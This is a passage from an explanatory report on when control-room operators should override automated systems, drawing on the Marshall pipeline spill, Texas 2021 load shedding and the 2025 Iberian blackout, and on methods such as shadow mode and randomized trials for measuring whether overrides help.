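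| July 26, 4:00 a.m. | Controllers restarted the line and pumped for an hour. |
| 7:10 a.m. | They restarted it again, for at least 45 minutes. |
| 11:17 a.m. | Another utility phoned to report the leak, and controllers began to isolate the break. |

InsideClimate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* gives the restart times. The two restarts at Marshall totaled less than two hours of pumping but sent 683,000 gallons into the broken line, or 81 percent of the 843,000 gallons that escaped, according to ISHN, a trade magazine on industrial safety. Without them, the spill would have been about 160,000 gallons. Hesitation caused the harm at San Bruno, but the Marshall spill would have been far smaller if controllers had done nothing until morning.

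Operators could also have used the volume to test the explanation. A 30-inch pipe holds roughly 190,000 gallons per mile, so a vapor gap would have had to leave about three and a half miles of pipe completely empty to absorb all the oil from the two restarts. Comparing a running count of oil in and oil out with the largest plausible gap would have made column separation harder to believe as the night went on.

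Enbridge's controllers had made the same mistake in 1991, when they blamed column separation and a faulty instrument while they pumped oil into a broken line at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, for more than an hour. The company then adopted a 10-minute limit on running a pipeline with this kind of unresolved problem. The first restart at Marshall lasted six times that long. A regional manager who knew the rule's history approved a third restart, according to The Tyee, a Canadian news site, but the outside call came before it began.

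Canada's National Energy Board, which regulated the company's control room, found that staff had repeatedly misread alarms and had not followed approved procedures. The NTSB listed inadequate training among the causes and called the spill an "organizational accident." That description fits a mistake that lasted through three shifts. Incoming staff during the Marshall spill seem to have accepted the previous shift's explanation, whereas a newcomer at Three Mile Island may have questioned the accepted one.

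### Texas: cutting power to save the grid

In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power plants across Texas. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, had an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation out of service for more than two days, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2022), a presentation by the U.S. energy regulator FERC. That was nearly half of the highest winter demand the state had recorded.

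Early on February 15, ERCOT ordered local utilities to disconnect customers. Coleman's *2021 Cold Weather*, a presentation for NERC, reports that the cuts reached 20,000 megawatts and the orders lasted 70.5 hours. The grid's frequency fell to 59.3 Hz before it recovered. It was below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds, and more power plants could have disconnected to protect themselves if it had stayed there for 9 minutes.

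Automatic load shedding was the backup, with its first stage set to trigger at 59.3 Hz. The operators cut load just in time to make it unnecessary. They could act before the automatic relays because they knew that plants were failing and demand was high, while the relays responded only to frequency.

FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), which gives preliminary findings, describes the power cuts in Texas and neighboring regions as a way to avoid system-wide blackouts. FERC staff later praised ERCOT's operators for preventing a worse catastrophe, according to RTO Insider's *Praise for ERCOT Operators' Performance in February 2021*. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the cuts, but the risk that falling frequency would disconnect still more plants strongly supports the investigators' view.

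The cuts still left more than 4.5 million people without electricity, some for up to four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. NAES, a power-plant services company, reports at least 210 deaths, most of them connected to the outages. The operators' orders did not create the shortage, so some customers would have lost power whatever the operators did. The operators and local utilities could influence only how many customers lost power, which ones, and for how long.

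One of those choices made the shortage worse because some of the circuits that utilities switched off powered gas wells and processing plants, which in turn supplied power stations. ERCOT had not expected this, according to *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages* by MMUA, an association of Minnesota utilities. Nobody knows how much the cuts reduced the gas supply, because many of the important gas facilities had never been identified as critical. An automated scheduler using the same records would have made the same mistake faster.

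### Spain and Portugal: 84 seconds to collapse

On April 28, 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed because the voltage was too high. Operators in Spain manually controlled some of the equipment that could have lowered it, but that does not mean slow operators caused the blackout.

Voltage on a high-voltage grid depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power pulls the voltage down. A lightly loaded power line produces more reactive power than it absorbs, so voltage tends to rise when less electricity flows through the lines.

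In *Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, Gouverneur divides voltage controls into two groups. Operators manually connect and disconnect lines and shunt reactors (large coils that absorb reactive power). Power plants and some electronic equipment adjust their reactive power automatically. The automatic controls have to handle fast changes, while the manual ones set the general level.

The sequence below comes from *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, and from POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarizes the full 472-page report.

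| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:30 a.m. | The first significant voltage swings appeared. |
| 12:03 to 12:22 p.m. | Power flows oscillated in two episodes. Spanish and French operators reduced exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage. |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage began to climb at many points. About 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. |
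| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it. |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnected in several provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France failed. |

The plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage and made the next one more likely. Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but engineers had designed it for a shortage of generation, so it could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage.

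#### Why operator delay was not the cause

Operators had 57 seconds from when the voltage began to rise until the first major disconnection, and another 22 before the two countries began to lose synchronism with the rest of the European grid. In that time, they would have had to notice the rise, judge that it would continue, choose shunt reactors and switch them on. Some of these reactors were off because operators had reasonably disconnected them minutes earlier, when the oscillations briefly pulled the voltage too low.

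The investigators found no single cause. Manual switching was one weakness among many, and several of the others were in the automatic defenses:

- Wind and solar plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. When output fell, they absorbed less, whatever the voltage was doing.
- Some conventional plants did not deliver the required reactive power often enough, and they faced no financial penalty. Bialek (2026), in an independent analysis, counts only ten conventional plants that were providing fast voltage support, few of them in the south.
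- Spain let its 400-kilovolt grid reach 435 kilovolts, while some plants were allowed to disconnect at that same level. Others disconnected even earlier because of incorrect settings.

Operators also could not see in real time how far the plants' reactive power fell short of what the grid needed, pv magazine reports. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), said two months after the blackout that it had connected enough plants to provide fast voltage control, but the final investigation found that this support had not been effective.

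The investigators' simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The simulations do not prove that the unused reactors alone would have been enough. Operators could have reconnected some of them during the quiet period of about ten minutes after the oscillations. But voltage was within its normal range then, and nobody knew that the next problem would be high voltage rather than another oscillation.

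#### What the investigators recommended

The panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors, since manual control had proved too slow. It also wanted generators to respond to voltage directly, Spain to keep to the narrower European range of 380 to 420 kilovolts, and grid operators to see their remaining reactive power in real time. It said emergency plans should cover fast changes in voltage as well as frequency. The recommendations are voluntary, though Bialek reports that Spain's system operator has begun authorizing renewable plants to control voltage.

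Automatic controls can include a deliberate delay. Bialek points out that transformers with automatic voltage control wait before acting, to avoid needless switching. Engineers choose that delay in advance, and a bad choice could make an automatic reactor too slow as well.

### What the cases share and what hindsight hides

In three of the four cases, operators relied on an indirect sign that was usually reliable but failed in the emergency. The pressurizer level usually reflected the amount of water in the reactor. Low pressure after a pipeline shutdown could well mean vapor. A connected power plant normally helps to control voltage. Texas operators had a better measure, because frequency responds directly to the balance of supply and demand. They could see within seconds whether each cut had helped.

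Rules written in advance mattered in all four cases, but they did not always help. The Texas operators had the authority to order cuts and used it. Enbridge's 10-minute rule was sound, but its staff exceeded the limit. The rule against filling the pressurizer led the operators at Three Mile Island toward the wrong action, because the people who wrote it had not considered a leak at the top of the tank.

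In both Spain and Texas, operators solved one problem but created another elsewhere. Calming the oscillations raised Spain's voltage, and the power cuts that saved the Texas grid also cut power to gas facilities. Neither result shows that the operators were wrong to act. Without the power cuts, the Texas grid might have collapsed before the gas shortage could affect it.

Investigation reports make these events look clearer than they were at the time, because the reader already knows that the pipe is broken and pays attention to the alarms that confirm it. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and most of them did not point to the stuck valve.

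The reports are also a badly skewed sample. Suppose control room operators overrule automatic equipment 1,000 times. They are right 990 times, and their ten mistakes cause damage. If investigators examine only the mistakes that cause damage, every published override will be a mistake, even though operators were nearly always right. Even the success in Texas received close study mainly because so many people died. These cases can therefore show how interventions go wrong, but not how often they do.

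Restarting the pipeline at Marshall could have been a mistake even if the controllers were right that vapor was the more likely cause of the alarms, because the decision also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Vapor may well account for almost all such alarms. But suppose that pumping into a broken pipe does 1,000 times as much harm as leaving a sound one idle until someone has checked it. By the earlier rule for choosing a default, restarting without a check then makes sense only if fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such alarms come from a break.

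### Which lessons carry over to a task list

Storm dispatchers usually have minutes or hours to act, and they can turn a truck around. The timings from Spain or Three Mile Island are therefore a poor guide to how long a dispatcher may take. The lessons about information and authority are more applicable, although nobody has tested them experimentally in dispatch.

The valve light at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to the valve, but operators read it as the valve's position. Scheduling software can cause the same confusion if it marks a job "crew assigned" while the crew is stuck behind a fallen tree. The screen should show separately whether a crew has been sent, whether it has confirmed its arrival, whether the repair is finished, and whether power has been restored.

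Marshall suggests putting a time limit on operators' explanations for dismissing the scheduler's warnings. The software could record each explanation along with what would prove it wrong. An operator might write, "Crew 7 looks stationary because its tracker is faulty; it should call in by 3:15." If no call comes, the warning returns and goes to a different operator. Incoming staff would see that the explanation was still unconfirmed. The company also has to decide who may extend the deadline, or the limit may fail as the 10-minute rule did.

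Operators and software can both miss the same critical customers, as they did with the gas facilities in Texas. More checking during the storm would not have identified these facilities, because nobody had recorded them as critical. A utility has to find such sites in advance, for instance by asking hospitals, water companies and fuel suppliers which other sites they depend on.

### How grid control rooms use AI in 2026

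In the most widely described uses, AI advises the people who make the decisions. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* that utilities use it to forecast demand and rank maintenance work. Uneven results and outputs that companies cannot audit are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct" what an AI system had read and done. That would be a serious problem after an accident, because investigators depend on records of what a system did.

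AI can also help operators handle floods of alarms. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a U.S. research organization, offers a free test version of a language-model tool that answers operators' questions in plain English, ranks alarms and summarizes the state of the network. EPRI (2026) lists faster decisions among the tool's benefits, but this is the developer's claim rather than a result from an emergency. At Marshall, the controllers had alarms but lacked the right explanation for them. A language model might have suggested a break, or it might have given a fluent but wrong explanation based on column separation. A tool like this would be safer if it always showed the most dangerous explanation that still fits the data, even when another is more likely.

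A more ambitious use is advising operators on what to switch. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an early design in which an AI agent trained to control a grid by itself instead needs an operator's approval to act. When a line fails or overloads, the agent searches for remedies and ranks the best ones. The operator can simulate the effect of each before confirming one.

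The agent produces its suggestions in less than three seconds, which is fast enough when an overloaded line can last several minutes. In Spain, the operator would have had at most 54 seconds to read the list, run a simulation and confirm before the first major disconnection. The operator's part would still have been the slow step, which supports the investigators' preference for automatic reactors.

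TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, is working on similar advice. It also takes part in AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for running power grids, railways and air traffic. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, studied how users experienced a tool for relieving overloaded parts of the grid. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, start from the problem that renewable energy brings more frequent overloads and narrower safety margins. Such studies can show whether operators find advice understandable and useful, but AI4REALNET does not yet appear to have published a live trial measuring whether the advice shortens emergencies.

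*AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the U.S. Department of Energy is funding AI to support grid operators in real time.

However, people do not approve every action. Nordic grid companies have been automating the activation of some reserves, which are power plants and other resources that make up for an unexpected surplus or shortage of power. Staff used to activate them mainly by telephone. The new system can activate reserves itself when the grid needs them, according to *Being in Control*, a thesis on control-room work (Svensson, 2025). It is probably the closest thing to an automated scheduler in these control rooms. Operators supervise it and take over if it fails.

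This also changes where operators can intervene. One grid expert told Svensson that automation makes it more important to decide early what data goes into the calculation. An operator who corrects a bad wind forecast at 2 p.m. may have more influence than one who tries to override the resulting activations at 3 p.m.

### What 15 Nordic operators think

Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators. They regarded automation as essential for a grid with more wind and solar power, but worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Svensson's thesis gives detailed answers from what appears to be the same survey:

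| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More automated tools will become increasingly common | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| More automated tools will make my tasks more efficient | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| I am optimistic about more automated tools | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Current tools improve my job performance | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| I am satisfied with my current tools | 4 | 2 | 9 |

The sample is too small for precise percentages. Even if the 15 operators had been chosen at random, 9 optimists among them would mean that the share among all operators could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to more than four-fifths. They were volunteers, and nobody knows how many others ignored the questionnaire. The reasons operators gave are more useful than the percentages.

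Their doubts came largely from experience. Some said that tools arrived with bugs, without proper training and with little input from their users. One complained that the alarm system gave the same priority to many different events. Another expected automation to have operators fixing bugs and studying algorithms, and doubted that they wanted those skills. Distrust of a tool that often fails is reasonable, though a manager might mistake it for algorithm aversion. Better testing would address this distrust more directly than a campaign to build trust.

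Several also worried about losing the skill to run the grid by hand. The new market rules make manual operation harder because operators now have to balance supply and demand for every quarter of an hour instead of every hour. If each period required three 4-minute phone calls, the calls would take up 20 percent of an operator's time with hourly periods and 80 percent with quarter-hourly ones. One respondent said that manual work every 15 minutes would be impossible. A company that plans to switch off the software and return to the telephone in an emergency may therefore need more operators on duty than on an ordinary day.

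## How to measure whether interventions help

When an operator overrides a schedule, crews follow the operator's list, and nobody sees how the scheduler's list would have turned out. A hospital that got its power back in two hours might have waited three under the scheduler's list, or only one. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcome anyone can observe. Courts face the same problem because nobody can learn whether a defendant held in jail would have missed a court date.

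### Why good overrides can look harmful

Operators intervene most often in the hardest cases, so the jobs they override would tend to go worse than the rest with or without the intervention. The table shows both possible outcomes for six invented repair jobs. A real utility would have only the data in the last column.

| Job | Outage under the scheduler's plan | Outage after an override | Outage in the records |
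|---|---|---|---|
| Blown fuse | 40 minutes | No override | 40 minutes |
| Fallen branch | 50 minutes | No override | 50 minutes |
| Broken pole | 60 minutes | No override | 60 minutes |
| Line beyond a flooded road | 200 minutes | 150 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Line on an icy hill | 180 minutes | 160 minutes | 160 minutes |
| Fault with a failed sensor | 220 minutes | 170 minutes | 170 minutes |

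Every override saved time, with an average saving of 40 minutes. But in the records, overridden jobs take an average of 160 minutes, while the others take 50. A manager who compared these averages would conclude that overrides add 110 minutes, and might forbid them.

The error can also favor bad overrides. If operators tend to move quick jobs to the front, the overridden jobs will have short outages even when the reordering delays the other jobs. The outcome measure therefore has to cover every job that a change affects, including those it delays.

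A scheduler's accuracy is hard to judge for a similar reason. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, point out that a correct warning looks wrong afterward if staff act on it and prevent the harm. For example, if a crew props up a pole that was about to fall, the warning looks like a false alarm in the log.

### Five ways to estimate the missing outcome

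The methods below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What it needs | What it can show | When it would be unethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing raw averages | Ordinary logs | Where to look more closely | As grounds for disciplining an operator |
| Matching similar cases | Many cases with detailed records | The effect of overrides, if the records are complete | As grounds for banning overrides that rest on unrecorded facts |
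| Replaying incidents | Recorded incidents and a tested simulator | The likely result of the other plan | As the only evidence for removing a check that protects lives |
| Running the scheduler silently | Live data and a log that nobody acts on | What the scheduler would have proposed | If staff noticed an urgent danger in the hidden output and ignored it |
| Assigning review at random | Many low-risk cases and real doubt about which option is better | The average effect of review | If either option could cause serious or lasting harm |

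#### Matching similar cases

Comparing each overridden job with a similar one that the operator left alone is fairer than comparing raw averages. The paired jobs need to have about the same damage, weather, driving distance and number of customers. The method works only if the records include everything that influenced both the operator's choice and the outcome.

Logs often don't record what operators know. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026), a study of dispatchers who send specialist medical teams, reports that the dispatchers keep each team's status and their estimate of when it will be free only in memory. Two calls can therefore look identical in the log even though the dispatcher knew that a team was about to become available for one of them.

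When people act on unrecorded information, the data may only narrow the effect of their decisions to a range, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains. Suppose crews finished 70 of 100 overridden jobs on time. Under the scheduler's plans, anywhere from none to all 100 might have finished on time, so the overrides could have led to anywhere from 70 more on-time jobs to 30 fewer.

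Suppose the operators' notes prove that in 40 cases the scheduler's route was blocked and the crew would have been late. The scheduler's plans could then have finished at most 60 jobs on time, so at least 10 more jobs finished on time because of the overrides. Good notes can show whether overrides helped even when the size of the benefit is uncertain.

#### Replaying incidents in a simulator

Waymo used replay to estimate what its cars would have done if the person behind the wheel had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators on board. For each takeover, Waymo fed the recorded sensor data into the software version the car had been using and simulated the path the car would have taken. If that path overlapped with another road user's recorded path, Waymo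 also simulated how the other person would have reacted.

The simulated car touched something in less than 0.1 percent of takeovers, for a total of 29 simulated contacts. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of how much harm they prevented. This does not mean that the operators' judgment was poor, because only a tiny fraction of the takeovers had to do with safety.

Estimating what would have happened without an intervention requires simulating other people's reactions, because they would have behaved differently too. Suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian, but the operator took over and drove on. The driver behind had no reason to brake, so replaying that driver's recorded movements with the software in control would show a rear-end collision that the driver would probably have avoided.

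Schwall and colleagues call their simulations "informative, but not definitive," even though each covers only a few seconds. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) limits its predictions to about the first second after a changed action, before other drivers have much time to respond. A storm replay has to cover hours, and one crew's late arrival can change every later assignment.

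A utility can check its simulator by replaying lists that nobody changed and comparing the simulated times with the real ones, though those lists probably cover the easier cases. It should also simulate both the scheduler's plan and the operator's, because comparing a simulated plan with a real outcome favors the simulation, as the earlier storm replay did. The MIT experiment avoided this problem because its obedient operator flew in the same simulator as everyone else.

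#### Running the scheduler silently

In silent running, or shadow mode, the scheduler produces lists from live data while people dispatch crews without seeing those lists. The company gets the scheduler's actual proposal at each decision, including any mistakes caused by late or missing data.

Those mistakes can be severe. *The silent trial* describes software for detecting a kidney obstruction in infants. Its score measured how often it rated an infant with the obstruction as more likely to have it than an infant without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The score fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live cases, partly because the patients' ages and the image format had changed. After corrections, the score was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two more silent tests.

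Silent running can also test software that prioritises a queue. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a trial in which software ranked X-rays while radiologists worked as usual. The results helped the hospital choose settings and prepare its safety documents.

This method shows how often the scheduler and the operator disagree, but not which is right. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI and hospital staff extracted the same quality data from patient records, and human error accounted for nearly half of the discrepancies. A utility should therefore have experts judge both lists without telling them which one came from the software. Even then, silent running cannot show how operators would act after seeing the scheduler's lists.

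The ethical risk of a silent test is low because nobody acts on the output. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says such studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent tests in healthcare. A utility should at least decide beforehand who may disclose the hidden output if it suggests that a crew is in danger.

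#### Assigning review at random

To test whether operator review helps, a company first selects low-risk scheduling proposals, such as the order of routine repairs. A computer then sends a random half to an operator and the other half straight to the crews. If there are enough hard cases, the random split spreads them about evenly between the two groups. The company has to compare all the reviewed proposals with all the unreviewed ones, because hard cases would distort the result if it looked only at the proposals the operator changed.

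*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes a related design that randomizes, for each case, whether a person sees the AI's recommendation. With suitable statistical methods, researchers can then compare decisions made by people with AI, by people alone and by AI alone.

The main obstacle is the number of cases. A common rule of thumb for the number each group needs is

16 × (s / d)²

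where d is the average difference that the trial should be able to detect and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much outcomes vary. If s is 40 minutes and review saves 3 minutes on average, each group needs about 2,800 proposals. The saving of 0.35 minutes in the earlier invented example would take about 209,000.

A trial that randomizes individual overrides needs far fewer cases. For low-risk lists, operators would enter the changes they want, and a random draw would decide which go ahead. If overrides save 20 minutes on average, 64 proposed changes in each group would be enough. The car-parts chain did something similar when it randomly chose stores to follow the software instead of its merchants. Operators would need a way to insist on a change when they know of a danger. In the EU, ignoring an override at random could also breach Article 14 if the system is high-risk.

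Shared crews complicate either trial because sending a crew to one job may take it away from another, so the two groups affect each other. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomizing whole sites or groups of decision-makers in such cases. A utility could switch operator review on and off by district or by shift, but it would need many shifts, because hundreds of jobs in the same storm are not independent tests.

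A company that can't randomize may be able to use an existing cutoff. Suppose only jobs that affect at least 500 customers get a review. Jobs that affect 490 and 510 customers should be nearly alike, so a sudden difference in results at 500 probably comes from the review. This method is called regression discontinuity. The alternatives that Poursoltan and colleagues list include this method and introducing the software at different sites on different dates.

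Results may also depend on which operators took part. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, suggests assigning advisors to students at random to separate the effect of the advisors' judgment from that of the software. Random queues at the radiology company served a similar purpose.

### Why a one-session experiment can mislead

Operators' behavior changes as they use a scheduler. They may come to trust it too much, grow tired of its false alarms, or learn when it tends to be wrong. In the trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, the median participant made 28 decisions, about as many as a busy storm operator might make in an hour.

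Comparing the four groups separates the effects of using software for the first time, getting used to it, and losing it again. The invented figures below show how these effects differ, with all four groups tested in the same month.

| Operators | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never used the scheduler | 70% |
| Are using it for the first time | 80% |
| Have used it for six months and still have it | 74% |
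| Used it for six months and have just lost it | 65% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 10 percentage points. As operators get used to the scheduler, they lose 6 of those points (the habituation effect), so the lasting gain is 4. A one-session experiment would measure a gain of 10. The last row shows a skilling effect of −5 points, so operators who have used the scheduler now do worse without it than if they had never used it.

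A scheduler can have a negative effect at first and a positive one later. A company that tested such a scheduler for one afternoon might reject it when its operators only needed more practice. If the benefit shrinks over time instead, the company cannot tell from the figures whether operators accept too many of the scheduler's suggestions or ignore too many, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the operators.

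Randomizing case by case whether operators see the scheduler's advice does not capture the full effect of habituation, even in a long trial. Operators who see the advice in only half of the cases don't form the same habits as operators who always see it. Wang and Baiocchi modeled three kinds of habituation: growing automation bias, growing fatigue with wrong advice, and gradual learning about when to trust the software. Their formulas imply that in each model, a long trial with advice in half of the cases misses half of the habituation effect. If fatigue is growing, the trial makes the software look better than it will be in daily use.

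Their alternative, the stepped double wedge, randomly assigns people to always have the software, never have it, get it at different dates, or lose it at different dates. A simple version with five time periods needs at least 10 people, but many more are needed for a usefully precise estimate. In their simulations of automation bias, the design needed at least 175 people to estimate the average effect more accurately than case-by-case randomization when earlier use of the software had a strong influence, and about 3,700 when the influence was weak.

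Few utilities have enough storm operators for a trial, so several would have to run one together. A single company can still give operators comparable test cases in the first week, after three months and after a year, and report each result separately. It should start the series again after a major software update, because operators then have to get used to a different scheduler.

### What to record for each decision

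All of these methods depend on records that the company must start collecting before it needs them. An entry for one override might look like this:

| Record | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Proposed list, with software version and settings | Version 4.2, severe-cold weights: crew 7 to job 31, then job 18 |
| Information shown | Road map from 1:40 p.m., crew 7's position from 1:55 p.m. |
| Change | Job 18 moved ahead of job 31 |
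| Stated reason | Bridge to job 31 closed, crew 7 by radio, 2:06 p.m. |
| Times | List shown 2:05, opened 2:07, changed 2:08, sent 2:09 |
| Outcome | Job 18 restored at 4:10, job 31 at 5:30; road agency confirmed the closure |

The company needs to record the same details, except the change and its reason, for lists that the operator accepted, so that it can compare them with the overrides. It also has to save the information as it appeared on the screen when the operator decided, because by the next morning the map will include the closed bridge and the scheduler's list will look like an obvious mistake.

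Many utilities may lack such records. According to the expert Wilden interviewed, most could not retrace an AI system's steps or explain its decisions. That is one person's judgment rather than a survey result, but a utility can check its own case by trying to reconstruct a decision from last winter. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, reports that New York regulators see new risks to critical infrastructure as utilities use more AI.

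### Measures that warn of trouble

Trials take months or years, so a control room also needs figures it can check every week. These figures can't prove that interventions help or hurt, but a change in one is a reason to investigate.

| Measure | Warning sign | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Gets shorter while lists get longer | Whether operators still read the lists |
| Override rate by operator | Changes suddenly, or differs widely between operators with similar cases | Whether the operators have different information or different habits |
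| Share of overrides that helped | Falls from one season to the next | Whether operators' reasons have become weaker |
| Longest wait in a surge | Exceeds the time available for an urgent request | Which requests the software could group or settle |

The third measure requires people to examine individual overrides. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* shows how to do this with a sample. Reviewers examined 300 overridden warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys, 200 from clinicians who overrode warnings often and 100 from the rest. The reviewers did not know any clinician's override rate, and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements.

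A sample like this needs weighting. Suppose frequent overriders make 30 percent of all overrides, and 40 percent of their overrides helped, compared with 80 percent of everyone else's. The simple average across the 300 sampled cases would be 53 percent, but the true share of overrides that helped is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 80, or 68 percent.

Reviewers should also judge separately whether the override was reasonable given what the operator knew and whether it probably helped. Diverting a crew because of a credible report of a gas leak is reasonable even if the report turns out to be false.

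### Why an override rate has no correct value by itself

The operator in the earlier invented example corrects 60 percent of wrong proposals and wrongly overrides 5 percent of right ones. When 5 percent of proposals are wrong, this operator overrides 7.75 percent of all proposals, and 39 percent of those overrides are corrections. A second operator who corrects 30 percent of wrong proposals and wrongly overrides about 6.6 percent of right ones has the same override rate, but only 19 percent of those overrides are corrections. In an unusual storm where 20 percent of proposals are wrong, the first operator's override rate would rise to 16 percent without any change in skill or attitude.

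Override rates in real use are just as hard to interpret. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies of medication warnings, found average override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 percent. The share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 percent. A rate of 90 percent could therefore mean that doctors ignore good warnings or that most of the software's warnings are useless.

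Angelova and colleagues found that judges who beat the algorithm and judges who did worse overrode it about equally often and for similar defendants. The better judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, calls even a sample of 62 judges small, so a utility has another reason not to rank a dozen operators on one season's overrides.

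Agreement with the software is no better as a target. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, outcomes improved when workers had access to an algorithm's risk scores, even though they did not direct more investigations toward children with higher scores. They used other information to decide where to investigate, so a manager who measured only agreement would have judged the tool a failure. A target rate could also lead operators to skip useful changes or add pointless ones to meet it.
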